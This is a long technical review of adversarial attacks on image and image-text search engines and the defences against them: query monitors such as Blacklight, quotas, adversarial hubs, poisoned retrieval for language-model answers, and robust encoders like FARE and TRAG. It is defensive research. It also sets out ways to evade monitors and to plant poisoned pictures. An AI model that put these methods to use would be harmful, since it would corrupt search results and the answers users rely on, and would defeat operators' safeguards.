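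This is much better than the blur test alone, but a smarter attacker might do better than the one tested. The attack in these tests kept trying to widen the gap between outputs and bits, which works against matching the target code. An attacker could instead widen the gap only until it passes the detector's threshold, then concentrate on matching the code. The gap measurement also has no direct equivalent for real-valued descriptors, which are not rounded to bits.

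### Fingerprinting a stream of queries

An attack that learns from an engine's answers has to send many similar pictures, and the engine can look for them. Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed this defense for classifiers in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). Their system compares each query with earlier ones from the same account and bans the account if the queries are too similar. An attacker can get around it by spreading the queries over several accounts.

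Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, compare each query with everyone's earlier queries and reject the query instead of banning the account. To make this fast, Blacklight reduces each picture to a fingerprint:

1. It rounds pixel values into bins 50 levels wide, so that most small changes disappear.
2. It lays the values out in one long row and slides a window along it, one value at a time. A 32 by 32 colour picture has 3,072 values, which give 3,053 windows of 20 values each.
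3. It turns each window into a number with a one-way hash function and a secret random value. Unlike a perceptual hash, this function gives a completely different number if anything in the window changes.
4. It keeps the 50 highest numbers as the fingerprint.
5. It rejects the query if more than 25 of these numbers match those of any one stored fingerprint.

Changing one rounded value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 windows, so an attacker must change about three values, on average, to replace one number in the fingerprint. The attacker cannot work out which windows supply those numbers without knowing the secret value.

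On ImageNet, Blacklight detected four of the five attacks tested after an average of two to seven queries, and the fifth after 48. No attack succeeded within 100,000 queries, and fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test pictures caused a false alarm. Very short attacks were harder to detect. When Li and colleagues kept only ten queries from each recorded attack on CIFAR-10, detection rates ranged from 31% to 100%.

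### How attackers adapted

An attacker can infer from a rejection that two queries were too similar. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, used this feedback to find how far apart queries must be to get through, and raised attack success against such monitors from almost 0% to almost 100%. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) responded in *Query Provenance Analysis* with a method that examines whole groups of queries. It links each new query to the most similar earlier one if the two are more alike than unrelated pictures usually are. It then adds up the similarities within each connected group and looks for unusually high totals. Finally, a small neural network checks whether the group has the shape of an attack, in which clusters of trial pictures branch off from a path of gradual progress.

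Suppose an attacker keeps every query at a 40% match with its nearest predecessor. Blacklight does not detect the attack because it requires more than half the numbers to match. After 20 queries, however, the group has 19 links totaling 7.6, while two nearly identical holiday photographs have a single link worth at most 1.

In tests on four image collections, Feng and colleagues' adaptive attack succeeded 77.6% of the time against Blacklight and 4.1% of the time against the newer query provenance analysis. The newer method needed about 20 queries on average to detect an attack, compared with five for Blacklight. On CIFAR-10, two attacks still succeeded against it in 18% and 20% of attempts, because they needed fewer than ten queries for some images.

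Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, evaded Blacklight by changing one value in every window. However, when they retested the adaptive attack on Blacklight, it produced weaker results than in earlier tests. It never succeeded on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet it succeeded in 35% to 55% of attempts after tens of thousands of queries. Blacklight had a 0% detection rate against a newer attack on classifiers, presented in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026).

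A stricter monitor raises more false alarms. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) analyses this trade-off mathematically. Lee and colleagues found that Blacklight flagged at least 96 of 100 harmless sequences of camera stills. Retuning Blacklight removed these false alarms, but it then caught only 53 of 100 attacks on CIFAR-10 and 41 of 100 on ImageNet. Their own system flagged no stills and caught every attack, by also checking whether the classifier's confidence drifts over time. That check relies on class probabilities, which an image search engine does not have.

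### Monitoring an image search engine

Blacklight and query provenance analysis were designed for classifiers, and neither appears to have a published test on image retrieval. Blacklight could run on a search engine unchanged, because its fingerprints depend only on pixels. It would probably recognise many of QAIR's searches, because each step of QAIR in its benchmark tests changes a pixel by only about 2.5 levels. In the ImageNet tests by Lee and colleagues, attackers needed random noise of up to about 8 levels per pixel to get past Blacklight.

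The bigger problem is that attacks on retrieval can need so few queries. Both monitors clear their records periodically, typically once a day, so an attacker can stop when rejected and continue after the reset. The fastest attack on a classifier would take about three years against Blacklight this way, at roughly one query a day. QAIR needed an average of 33 searches on Bing, so it would take about a month at that pace. It would take two days against query provenance analysis, which lets about 20 queries through before reacting. Keeping records for longer would help, but it would require more storage and produce more accidental matches.

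Accidental matches may also be more common in image search. Thousands of people may search with the same viral photograph or the same shop's picture of a shoe, and Blacklight would reject every copy after the first. Query provenance analysis handles near-identical pictures better. It raised false alarms for 0.23% of queries on frames from face videos, compared with 31.7% for Blacklight. But its tests did not include a picture that many people crop, compress and search with independently.

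### Quotas and shorter lists

Limiting searches is simpler than monitoring them and doesn't require judging the pictures. The table shows what an attacker could do with 500 searches a day, the limit for free users of JD's image search.

| Attack | Searches needed | At 500 searches a day |
|---|---|---|
| Universal pattern made on CLIP | 1 per picture | 500 pictures a day |
| QAIR on Bing | 33 per picture on average | 15 pictures a day |
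| Order attack in simulation | 1,000 per picture | 2 days per picture |
| Training QAIR's surrogate | 1,111 in total | 3 days, once |
| Older decision-based attacks | Up to 10,000 per picture | Up to 20 days per picture |

A daily quota of 500 queries would seriously hinder only the least efficient attacks. The quota would have to be below about 33 to interrupt a typical QAIR attack, and a limit that low would also affect a customer who spends an afternoon comparing furniture. Even then, the attacker could continue the next day or open a second account.

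Shorter result lists make it harder to train a surrogate like QAIR's, but they do much less to stop an attacker from measuring progress. QAIR's score for the top 16 results puts 99.9% of its weight on the first ten, so cutting the list to ten removes almost nothing the attacker uses. It also leaves the attacker fewer images to push out of the results. Withholding similarity scores is sensible and barely affects users, but QAIR and the order attack already work without them.

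### Perturbations made elsewhere

No query monitor can detect a perturbation being prepared entirely on a surrogate model, because the attacker runs every trial on their own computer and sends the engine only the finished picture. Blacklight then has no earlier version to compare it with, and query provenance analysis has no group of queries to examine. Reusing a universal pattern doesn't expose the attacker either, because each photograph it is added to is different.

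Li and colleagues, who developed Blacklight, acknowledge this limit and recommend combining the monitor with adversarial training. In their test on CIFAR-10, combining three adversarially trained networks stopped every attack crafted on a surrogate. Image search engines would need a similar defence, since the CLIP-made pattern fooled commercial engines with a single upload per picture. A detector for single queries could also help if it caught such patterns without rejecting too many honest searches. Quotas and query monitors do not affect a seller who uses a surrogate to perturb a product photograph, because the seller adds the picture to the database without searching.

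## Which attacks carry over to joint image-text search

Most of the attacks so far target engines that compare pictures with pictures. CLIP and similar models let people search for pictures with words. CLIP has one network for pictures and one for text, and both output vectors in the same space, called the joint image-text embedding. Training on batches of captioned pictures raises the cosine similarity between each picture and its own caption and lowers it between mismatched pairs. To answer a text query, the search engine turns the words into a vector and ranks every picture by the cosine similarity between its stored vector and the query's. The picture network works as it does in ordinary image search, so an attacker with the model can still compute gradients from a picture's vector back to its pixels.

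### Hash codes for pictures and text

Researchers were attacking joint image-text spaces before CLIP appeared in 2021. One target was cross-modal hashing, which trains two networks to give a picture and a matching text similar binary codes. *Cross-Modal Learning with Adversarial Samples* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2019) introduced CMLA, an attack that perturbs a picture or a text so that it no longer finds matches in the other medium. CMLA also tries to keep a perturbed picture close to related pictures, because a query that failed in every kind of search would look suspicious.

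Let $\Gamma$ be half the inner product of the perturbed picture's outputs and those of a related text, and $\Theta$ the same quantity for a related picture. Apart from a penalty on pixel changes, CMLA minimises

$$\log\big(1 + e^{\Gamma}\big) + \log\big(1 + e^{-\Theta}\big)$$

The first part falls as the perturbed image moves away from the text, and the second falls as the perturbed image moves closer to the other image. The signs are reversed for unrelated items.

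The table gives mAP before and after 500 iterations of the white-box attack on two hashing models with 32-bit codes. The perturbation budget for images was 8.

| Query | DCMH, FLICKR-25K | SSAH, FLICKR-25K | DCMH, NUS-WIDE | SSAH, NUS-WIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture, searching texts | 74.9 → 52.1 | 80.5 → 66.5 | 60.7 → 45.7 | 66.0 → 46.0 |
| Text, searching pictures | 79.7 → 56.1 | 80.5 → 58.9 | 61.4 → 37.1 | 67.7 → 35.1 |

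The remaining scores look high because, as in the DHTA tests, any shared label counts as a match. Ordinary NUS-WIDE queries in those tests scored 38.3 against a random class, so scores of 35 to 37 are probably close to what an unrelated query would get.

The text results call for more caution. These models represent a text as a list of 1,000 or more numbers that record which words from a fixed vocabulary it contains. Li and colleagues let the attack shift each number by up to 0.01, but a word is either in a text or not, so typing can't produce such a small shift. The second row shows that the text network is sensitive to small changes in its input, but not that anyone could attack a search by typing.

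Later work reduced the access that attackers need and gave them more control over the results. Li, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack on Deep Cross-Modal Hamming Retrieval*, present AACH, an attack that works when the model's internals are hidden. They report that it needs fewer interactions with the model than earlier attacks and does about as well. *Targeted Adversarial Attack Against Deep Cross-Modal Hashing Retrieval* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) studies attacks that make the system return results the attacker chooses. *MLCA* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with full access to the model, by repeatedly weakening an item's links to its true matches and creating false ones. *FPAD* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) guides the attack with learned prototype codes, much as ProS-GAN does for images alone, and then trains the model on the perturbed examples.

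### A sentence as the target

The altered flower described earlier imitated the descriptor of a tower. In a joint space, the target can be a sentence. With $E_I$ and $E_T$ for the picture and text networks, $x$ for the original picture, $\delta$ for the perturbation and $y$ for the sentence, the attacker minimises

$$L(\delta) = 1 - \cos\big(E_I(x + \delta),\ E_T(y)\big)$$

This attack uses the descriptor-matching loss from the flower example, but with the sentence's vector in place of the tower's. Zhang, Jha and colleagues (*Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, 2023) tested it on ImageBind and AudioCLIP, which add sound to CLIP's pictures and text. They gave each of 100 ImageNet photographs a random target of the form "A photo of a [label]". An attack succeeded if the perturbed photograph was closer to its target than to any other label.

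| Budget, out of 255 | ImageBind: success | ImageBind: cosine with target | AudioCLIP: success | AudioCLIP: cosine with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, true label as target | 67% | 0.29 | 27% | 0.14 |
| 1 | 93% | 0.57 | 90% | 0.36 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.87 | 100% | 0.65 |
| 16 | 100% | 0.96 | 100% | 0.78 |

A change of one level per pixel was nearly always enough, and it brought the photograph much closer to the false label than photographs usually are to their true ones. In ImageBind, the embeddings of a photograph and its label are about 73 degrees apart. The flower had to rank above real photographs of the tower, but a picture altered to match a sentence only has to rank above pictures that match the sentence loosely.

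This test found the label closest to a picture, whereas a text search finds the picture closest to a sentence. A picture with a cosine similarity of 0.96 would almost certainly come first in that search too, since genuine matches average 0.29. The success rates are for an undefended model. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025) cut them to almost zero on ImageBind by first rebuilding the picture with a generative model.

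### One picture for thousands of sentences

In image-only tests, promoting a picture became much harder as the number of unrelated queries grew. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) got a very different result with text queries in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*. Their attack turns a picture of the attacker's choice into a hub, which the engine returns for unrelated queries.

The attacker first collects $n$ sample queries with length-1 vectors $q_1, \dots, q_n$ and averages them:

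$$c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i$$

PGD then perturbs the picture for 1,000 steps to raise the cosine similarity between its vector and $c$. The main test used MS COCO, with 5,000 photographs as the database and 25,000 captions as queries. Zhang and colleagues made each hub from 100 random captions with a budget of 16, added it to the database and searched with all the captions. They did this for 100 hubs per model. They tested OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, with a ResNet-50 and with a vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a set of patches.

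| Model | Correct photograph first, no hub | Correct photograph first, with hub | Hub first | Hub in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 48.4% | 10.9% | 85.1% | 99.0% |
| OpenCLIP, vision transformer | 48.5% | 11.3% | 84.4% | 98.9% |
| OpenCLIP, ResNet-50 | 28.3% | 1.4% | 97.6% | 99.7% |
| AudioCLIP | 18.8% | 8.8% | 62.0% | 87.5% |

On ImageBind, the average hub ranked first for about 21,000 captions, while the ordinary photograph that ranked first most often did so for 102. Because a hub takes up only one place in the results, the correct photograph stayed in the top ten for 79.8% of captions, compared with 81.0% without the hub.

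**Averaging.** For any picture vector $v$ of length 1, the mean cosine with the sampled queries is exactly $v^\top c$, which is largest when $v$ points in the same direction as $c$. Aiming at the average is therefore the best way to raise the mean similarity, and it also avoids processing every query at each step. It works on new queries as well. If two captions have a mean cosine of $s$, a picture placed exactly at the centre of $n$ sampled captions has a cosine with a new caption of about

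$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s + (1-s)/n}}$$

In ImageBind $s$ is 0.219, which gives 0.22 for one sampled caption, 0.40 for ten and 0.46 for 100. The value cannot exceed 0.47, however many captions are sampled. This fits the experiment, in which success levelled off at about 100 captions. When the attack targeted the most central real caption instead of the average, the hub ranked first for only 11.8% of queries, so the averaging matters.

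Averaging cannot explain why text queries are so much more vulnerable than picture queries. Pictures in ImageBind are even closer together than captions, so an averaged target should work at least as well for picture queries. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a database of 200 bird photographs, and the ImageBind hub came first for only 5.5% of picture queries. It was in the top ten for 87.7%, but the top ten is 5% of such a small database.

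**Separate regions for pictures and text.** The difference probably comes from the competition. Zhang and colleagues measured these mean cosines in ImageBind, shown here with the corresponding angles:

| Pair | Mean cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Random picture and random caption | 0.014 | 89° |
| Two random captions | 0.219 | 77° |
| Two random pictures | 0.292 | 73° |
| Picture and its own caption | 0.311 | 72° |
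| Hub and a caption | 0.392 | 67° |
| Centre of all captions and a caption | 0.454 | 63° |

Captions occupy one region of the space and pictures another, a separation researchers call the modality gap. The hub is 67 degrees from a typical caption, but the correct photograph is usually farther away, at 72 degrees. A picture can't be close to many unrelated queries at once, as the circle example showed, but here the hub only has to be closer to each caption than the correct photograph is. When the query is a picture, the hub has to rank above pictures from the query's own region.

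**Larger budgets.** With a budget of 8, the ImageBind hub still came first for 62.8% of captions, and raising the budget from 16 to 64 only increased the rate from 85.1% to 91.5%. A larger budget may explain part of the contrast with Zhou and colleagues' car photographs, where the budget was 2, but not the contrast with their Fashion-MNIST results, where it was 77, or with the bird photographs, where it was 16.

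The role of the gap is inferred from the measured cosines. A stronger test would compare models with and without a gap. Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *One Pic is All it Takes*, a study of visual document search, which encodes each page as a picture. They compared CLIP with two newer models, ColPali and GME, on 1,000 pages. In a two-dimensional map of the vectors, CLIP had a distinct gap between pages and queries, while the newer models had very little. The table shows how often one perturbed page ranked first when the attacker had full access and a budget of 8. The ranges cover attacks tuned for three different answering models.

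| Queries to capture | CLIP | ColPali | GME |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Five related | 80–88% | 12–20% | 20–24% |
| Any, tested on unseen queries | 90–98% | 0% | 0% |

Promotion weakens as the number of queries grows on ColPali and GME, as it did in image-only search, but not on CLIP. This difference supports the gap explanation, but the models also differ in other ways. CLIP ranked a correct page first for only 21% of ordinary queries, compared with 67% for ColPali and 58% for GME, so the perturbed page had weaker competition on CLIP. ColPali keeps many vectors per page and matches each part of the query to the best of them. When Shereen and colleagues replaced the best match with an average, the attack's success rate on ColPali rose from 0% to 25%. The scoring rule can't fully explain the resistance, because GME uses ordinary cosine similarity and was equally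 resistant. The evaluation also used only about 20 unseen queries.

### Does a shared encoder solve the transfer problem?

Image-only attacks often failed on networks that the attacker did not have. Joint search might be easier to attack because many developers start from the same few public encoders, the networks that compute the vectors. Shereen and colleagues report that the CLIP version in their tests was downloaded 7.2 million times in one month in 2025, though downloads don't show how many search engines run it.

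The illusion study measured transfer at a budget of 16. Each row is the model on which Zhang and colleagues prepared the pictures.

| Prepared on | ImageBind | OpenCLIP, vision transformer | AudioCLIP | OpenCLIP, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | – | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenCLIP, vision transformer | 100% | – | 1% | 0% |
| AudioCLIP | 0% | 0% | – | 92% |
| OpenCLIP, ResNet-50 | 0% | 0% | 88% | – |

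The 100% rates are less impressive than they look because ImageBind keeps the visual encoder of a CLIP vision transformer, so the attacker practically has the target network already. AudioCLIP similarly starts from a ResNet-50 version of CLIP. The illusions transferred to a partly trained copy of AudioCLIP but not to the fully trained model.

Hubs transferred less widely. When Zhang and colleagues prepared a hub on three of the models and tested it on the fourth, it ranked first for 76.9% of captions on ImageBind and 76.2% on the OpenCLIP vision transformer. The rates were only 0.2% on AudioCLIP and 0.1% on the ResNet-50, even though the hub had been prepared on a closely related model each time. A hub may move closer to the captions on a related model, but not close enough to outrank thousands of correct photographs.

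More recent measurements on other models agree. In the 2025 document study, perturbed pages never reached the top five on a model that the attacker had not used. When the attacker prepared a page on all the models together, it still worked on CLIP, but it came first in only 40% of runs on ColPali and never on GME. *FAIRP* tested two CLIP-based retrievers and SigLIP, another image-text model. Pictures made for one retriever reached the top three on another for only 3% of queries. Captions, which the attacker could not control, had half the weight in that ranking, so the rate might be higher in a database that compares only pictures.

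Two tests on commercial systems had intermediate results. Zhang and colleagues attacked an image search application from the database company Pinecone that uses its own variant of CLIP. A hub prepared on OpenCLIP came first for 7.5% of picture queries and reached the top five for 31.7%, about half the top-five rate they got with full access to OpenCLIP. In the illusion study, 3% of pictures transferred directly to Titan, Amazon's private image-text model. Refining them with calls to Titan raised the success rate to 42%. This cost about $1.08 per picture at Amazon's prices, which corresponds to some 18,000 calls.

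The pattern made with CLIP that caused commercial engines to return hens did much better, but its target was much broader. An attack is therefore more likely to work when the target engine uses the attacker's encoder or a close descendant of it. The tests give little reason to expect a precisely aimed perturbation to work on an engine with an unrelated encoder.

An attacker who doesn't know the encoder can instead change what the picture visibly shows. Shereen and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to draw pictures for particular queries. The pictures ranked first in all runs on CLIP and GME and in 60% of runs on ColPali, which the researchers attribute partly to readable words in the pictures. GPT-5's pictures ranked first in only 20% to 40% of runs. *Vis-Poison* (2026) edits small parts of relevant pictures to make them misleading. In a database of 30,000 items, the edited pictures appeared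 in the results for 67% to 88% of queries across several joint encoders the attacker couldn't access. These pictures transfer because their visible content resembles an answer to the query. People can see the changes but may not recognise them as false.

### When the query is typed

QAIR and the order attack change an image query slightly, search again and compare the result lists, so they can't be applied directly to typed queries, which have no pixels. Someone who intercepted a typed query could replace words, but the edit would be visible and the perturbation budget would not apply. Both attacks should still work on joint engines that accept images as queries, since the ranking step is the same, though this is inferred from how the attacks work rather than measured.

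An attacker could also perturb a stored picture and track its rank for a fixed text query. Each trial would require a new upload and a wait for the engine to process it, so thousands of trials would be slow and conspicuous. Zhang and colleagues tested an easier case, where the attacker can get vectors directly from the hidden model. After up to 100,000 calls, hubs ranked first for 0.7% of captions on ImageBind and the OpenCLIP vision transformer, and for about 5% on the other two models. An attacker who sees only result lists would probably do worse, because ranks contain less information than vectors.

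It is more practical to prepare the picture in advance, but the attacker must then predict what people will type. Zhuang, Khramtsova and colleagues (2025), in *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks*, measured how much this matters using 1.2 million screenshots of Wikipedia pages. They had full access to two models, ColPali and DSE, and did not restrict themselves to small pixel changes.

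When the attacker knew a group of ten similar queries, the perturbed page came first every time on both models, DSE and ColPali, across ten groups, 100 irrelevant starting pages and three ways of changing the pixels. A page prepared on about 30,000 training queries did less well on unseen queries. On DSE, it came first for 11.8% of them and reached the top ten for 41.9%. On ColPali, the figures were 10.3% and 26.4%.

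Differences between the attacks may explain why the ColPali result differs from the 0% in Shereen and colleagues' test. Their attack had a budget of 8, took 250 steps instead of 3,000, and also had to make a language model give a chosen answer. ColPali is therefore harder to attack with one page for all queries, but not immune. No study has tested the COCO hubs in a database as large as the Wikipedia one, so their 85% may not hold at that scale.

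The attacks carried over unevenly to other collections. On DSE, the Wikipedia page reached the top five for 69% of queries in one document set and 53% in another, but for only 1% in a French set and 0.06% in a set of questions about tables and text. The success of the COCO hubs also depended on the type of query used to make them. Hubs made from short-video captions ranked first for 35.8% of COCO captions, compared with 10.6% for hubs made from sound captions and 4.8% for hubs made from bird descriptions. Real search phrases such as "cheap red shoes" may differ from COCO captions at least as much as the video captions do.

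An attacker interested in one subject has an easier task. Zhang and colleagues grouped captions by meaning and made a hub for each group. Each hub ranked first for every caption in its group, but the attack had used those captions to make it. Hubs made only from other datasets' captions still ranked first for 72% to 97% of COCO captions on the same subject. The image-only results had only suggested that related queries would be this much easier to capture. A hub for a single word did less well, ranking first for 28.6% of captions containing that word.

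The exact wording of a query usually matters little. When Shereen and colleagues rephrased the queries, the success rate changed only on ColPali, where it fell from 60% to 20% for a single query. Knowing the subject in advance is a stronger assumption, and *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that most attacks of this kind assume access to future queries.

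Much of this work concerns retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model bases its answer on items from a search. *FAIRP* plants pictures in a database of nearly 482,000 captioned pictures, where the system itself captions new pictures. Users' queries combine a photograph with a typed question. Among questions that the answering model got right only with the help of retrieval, three pictures made for each query turned 77.6% of the answers wrong, averaged over three retrievers and four answering models. The rate fell to 51.6% when a whole category of queries shared three pictures.

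A planted picture that reached the results didn't always change the answer. On SigLIP, in a version that compared only pictures, one planted picture reached the top three for every query but spoiled only 22.8% of the answers. Three planted pictures, which could fill all three places, spoiled 95.2%.

The researchers then reused the pictures in another collection where all the questions were plain text. When the database represented each item by its picture alone, at least one planted picture reached the top three results for 85% to 99% of questions. When captions supplied half the weight, the range fell to 18% to 27%. The modality gap would explain this drop, because a genuine caption lies in the same region as the question and so competes much better than a photograph does.

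### Comparing the attacks

| Attack | Result in joint image-text search | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Perturb a picture query to lose its matches | mAP fell by 14 to 23 points | Measured on hashing models, inferred for CLIP |
| Match a picture to a chosen sentence | 90–100% success | Measured with full access |
| Promote one page for one text query | First in 40–100% of runs | Measured with full access |
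| Promote one picture for unrelated text queries | First for 62–98% on CLIP and its relatives, 0–12% on newer document models | Measured with full access, with very different databases |
| Aim at one query on an unrelated encoder | In the top three or five for 0–3% | Measured |
| Learn from result lists by changing the query | Not possible with typed text, probably possible with pictures | Inferred |
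| Put the top results in a chosen order | Probably possible with picture queries | Inferred |

The last row is the least certain. With text queries, an attacker would have to perturb the stored pictures, and a seller normally controls only their own. The seller could try to make one of their pictures rank just ahead of a rival's for a particular query, but couldn't change how the other sellers' products rank relative to each other.

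## Which defences carry over to joint image-text search

The owner of a joint image-text search engine can either make the image encoder harder to fool or keep perturbed images out of the database. Researchers have adapted adversarial training to CLIP in two main ways, each resembling one of the triplet defences that Zhou and colleagues developed for image-only ranking.

### Holding a picture's vector in place

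The embedding-shifted triplet trains a network on pictures whose descriptors PGD has moved as far as possible. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, use nearly the same attack in a method called FARE, but they drop the triplet. With $E_I$ for the picture network in training and $E_0$ for a frozen copy of the original, the loss is

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(x) = \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \lVert E_I(x+\delta) - E_0(x) \rVert^2$$

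PGD searches for the perturbation that moves the image's vector farthest from its original position, and training moves the perturbed image's vector back toward that position. The method needs no labels or captions and leaves CLIP's text network unchanged.

FARE always pulls an image's embedding towards the one that a frozen copy of the original CLIP gives the clean image. No attack can change that target, so FARE avoids the misleading gradients that held back the older defence.

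Penalising distance from the frozen vectors also prevents collapse, where the network gives every picture the same vector. If the frozen vectors have length 1 and the mean cosine between two random pictures is $s$, a collapsed network has a mean squared distance of at least $1 - s$ from them. In ImageBind $s$ is 0.292, so that distance would be at least about 0.71. Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026) measured only 0.19 for FARE under attack on a version of CLIP, in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*.

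Schlarmann and colleagues prove that a small change in a picture's vector can only slightly change its cosine with any text. For vectors of length 1, the cosine changes by at most the distance the vector moves. But Cui and colleagues found a mean squared distance of 0.16 even on clean pictures, which is a distance of about 0.4. Genuine pairs in ImageBind have a cosine of only about 0.3, so a bound of 0.4 is too loose to guarantee that a ranking won't change.

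FARE may also preserve a weakness, because a network trained to reproduce the original vectors will probably reproduce the modality gap that seems to help hubs.

### Matching the right text

The anti-collapse triplet pulls a match and a non-match together and trains the network to separate them. In TeCoA, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, train the network to separate the right text from the wrong ones for a perturbed picture. If $t_1, \dots, t_K$ are the texts, $t_y$ is the right one and $\tau$ is a constant inherited from CLIP's training, the loss is

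$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\cos(E_I(x+\delta), E_T(t_y))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp\big(\cos(E_I(x+\delta), E_T(t_k))/\tau\big)}$$

If a photograph of a dog has a cosine of 0.30 with "dog" and 0.25 with "cat", and $\tau$ is 0.01, the loss is about 0.007. An attack that changes the cosines to 0.24 and 0.29 raises the loss to about 5, and training then has to make the cosine with "dog" the larger one again.

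The anti-collapse triplet defence leaves the query unperturbed, and TeCoA keeps the text vectors fixed. The triplet defence had to limit its attack during training to stop the network from collapsing, which means giving every picture the same vector. TeCoA can train against a full-strength attack because collapse does not give it a low loss. With 1,000 equally common classes, a collapsed network has a loss of at least $\log 1000$, or about 6.9.

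TeCoA originally used ImageNet class names as its training texts, which suits a classifier better than a search engine. "A dog asleep on a sofa" and "a dog running on a beach" are different queries, but pictures matching them can have the same label, in which case the loss does not train the network to keep them apart. Schlarmann and colleagues argue that training against a fixed set of texts can badly distort a picture's relation to all other texts. They also object that TeCoA does not constrain the length of the image vector. This matters for language models that take CLIP's raw vectors as input, but not for a search engine that ranks by cosine similarity, which ignores length.

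### What robust encoders achieve in retrieval

Newer methods combine the two ideas. QT-AFT, from *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), replaces class names with detailed captions and keeps vectors close to their original values. TRAG, from Cui and colleagues, changes which vector movements training penalizes most.

If a picture's length-1 vector moves by $\Delta$, its cosine with a text vector $s$ changes by $s^\top \Delta$. A movement at right angles to every text vector therefore has no effect on text search, but FARE penalizes it as heavily as any other. TRAG finds the directions in which the text network's output shifts when the numbers representing the words vary slightly, and gives the most weight to movements in those directions. Under attack in Cui and colleagues' tests, TRAG let vectors drift farther than FARE did, with a mean squared distance of 0.27 instead of 0.19, but it kept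 46% of the original model's correct classifications, while FARE kept 40%.

Cui and colleagues also tested retrieval after training the encoders on CC3M, a large collection of captioned web pictures. The table shows how often a COCO caption retrieved its own photograph. They attacked the pictures using PGD with a budget of 2.

| Encoder | Training | Correct photograph first, clean | First, attacked | In top ten, clean | In top ten, attacked |
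|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 33.3% | 0.0% | 69.0% | 0.3% |
| CLIP | TeCoA | 28.0% | 15.1% | 64.1% | 43.7% |
| CLIP | FARE | 31.3% | 17.4% | 67.2% | 48.4% |
| CLIP | QT-AFT | 34.3% | 20.2% | 70.5% | 52.9% |
| CLIP | TRAG | 35.8% | 21.6% | 71.7% | 55.3% |
| CoCa | None | 45.6% | 1.9% | 79.1% | 9.2% |
| CoCa | FARE | 40.9% | 25.8% | 76.2% | 59.9% |
| CoCa | TRAG | 43.0% | 29.3% | 78.1% | 64.4% |
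| SigLIP | None | 46.3% | 0.2% | 79.5% | 1.5% |
| SigLIP | FARE | 39.6% | 22.6% | 74.2% | 54.2% |
| SigLIP | TRAG | 43.4% | 26.9% | 78.2% | 61.4% |

FARE beats TeCoA on both clean and attacked pictures. This reverses the older result, in which the embedding-shifted triplet did much worse than the anti-collapse triplet. The most likely reason is that FARE trains the new encoder to match the embeddings of the frozen original. Captions also help, since QT-AFT and TRAG, which use them, do better than FARE in every row.

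On CLIP, TRAG scores higher on clean pictures than the undefended model, but the undefended model had no extra training on captions. A CLIP model trained on the same captions without perturbations would be a fairer baseline. On CoCa and SigLIP, which are also image-text models, TRAG lowers clean accuracy by about three points.

These figures measure how well an attacker can keep pictures out of the results of ordinary searches. Undefended CLIP's recall falls almost to zero, so the attack must have perturbed nearly every photograph. Cui and colleagues did not test a different attack, in which a spammer plants one picture that ranks high for many queries.

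Robust encoders such as FARE may offer some protection against hubs. The cosines that Zhang and colleagues measured in ImageBind imply that a typical picture's vector has to turn by at least 58 degrees for the picture to become a hub. Under attack, FARE's vectors were about 25 degrees from their original positions on average. But the two figures come from different models, the attack on FARE was probably not designed to move the vector as far as possible, and the hubs had a budget of 16. Robust encoders are rarely tested against budgets above 4, and a hub with a budget of 8 still came first for most captions on an undefended model.

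Adversarial training no longer seems to need too much computation for realistic retrieval models, though Zhang and colleagues doubted that it would scale to them. Schlarmann and colleagues estimate that training FARE takes about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP, and Cui and colleagues trained a small CLIP with TRAG in about four hours. The database's owner must also run every stored picture through the new network, because otherwise a hub already in the database keeps its old vector.

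None of this protects against changes to the text. Cui and colleagues tested TRAG on Flickr30k, another set of captioned photographs, and averaged its top-one and top-ten recall for text queries. The average was 79 on clean data, 64 when an attack perturbed the pictures, and 43 when an attack replaced words in the captions. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) trains the text network as well. In its tests, changing one or two characters of a query could make an ordinary CLIP return completely irrelevant pictures. People have no reason to corrupt their own searches, so this weakness matters mainly when someone else can alter the text, or when a CLIP-based content filter takes its queries from users.

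### Why classification tests flatter these encoders

Most tests of robust CLIP models use zero-shot classification, in which the model picks the best label for a picture from a list it was not trained on. Mao and colleagues reported an average improvement of over 31 points on ImageNet and 15 other datasets. With an attack budget of 2, Cui and colleagues raised average accuracy under attack from 0.4% to 35.1%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 65.6% to 59.6%.

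The average combines very different results. Under attack, TRAG was right 81% of the time on STL10, which has ten broad classes such as "ship" and "horse", but only 11% of the time on car models and 3% on aircraft types. This should worry a shop, because product search also has to make fine distinctions, among thousands of pictures.

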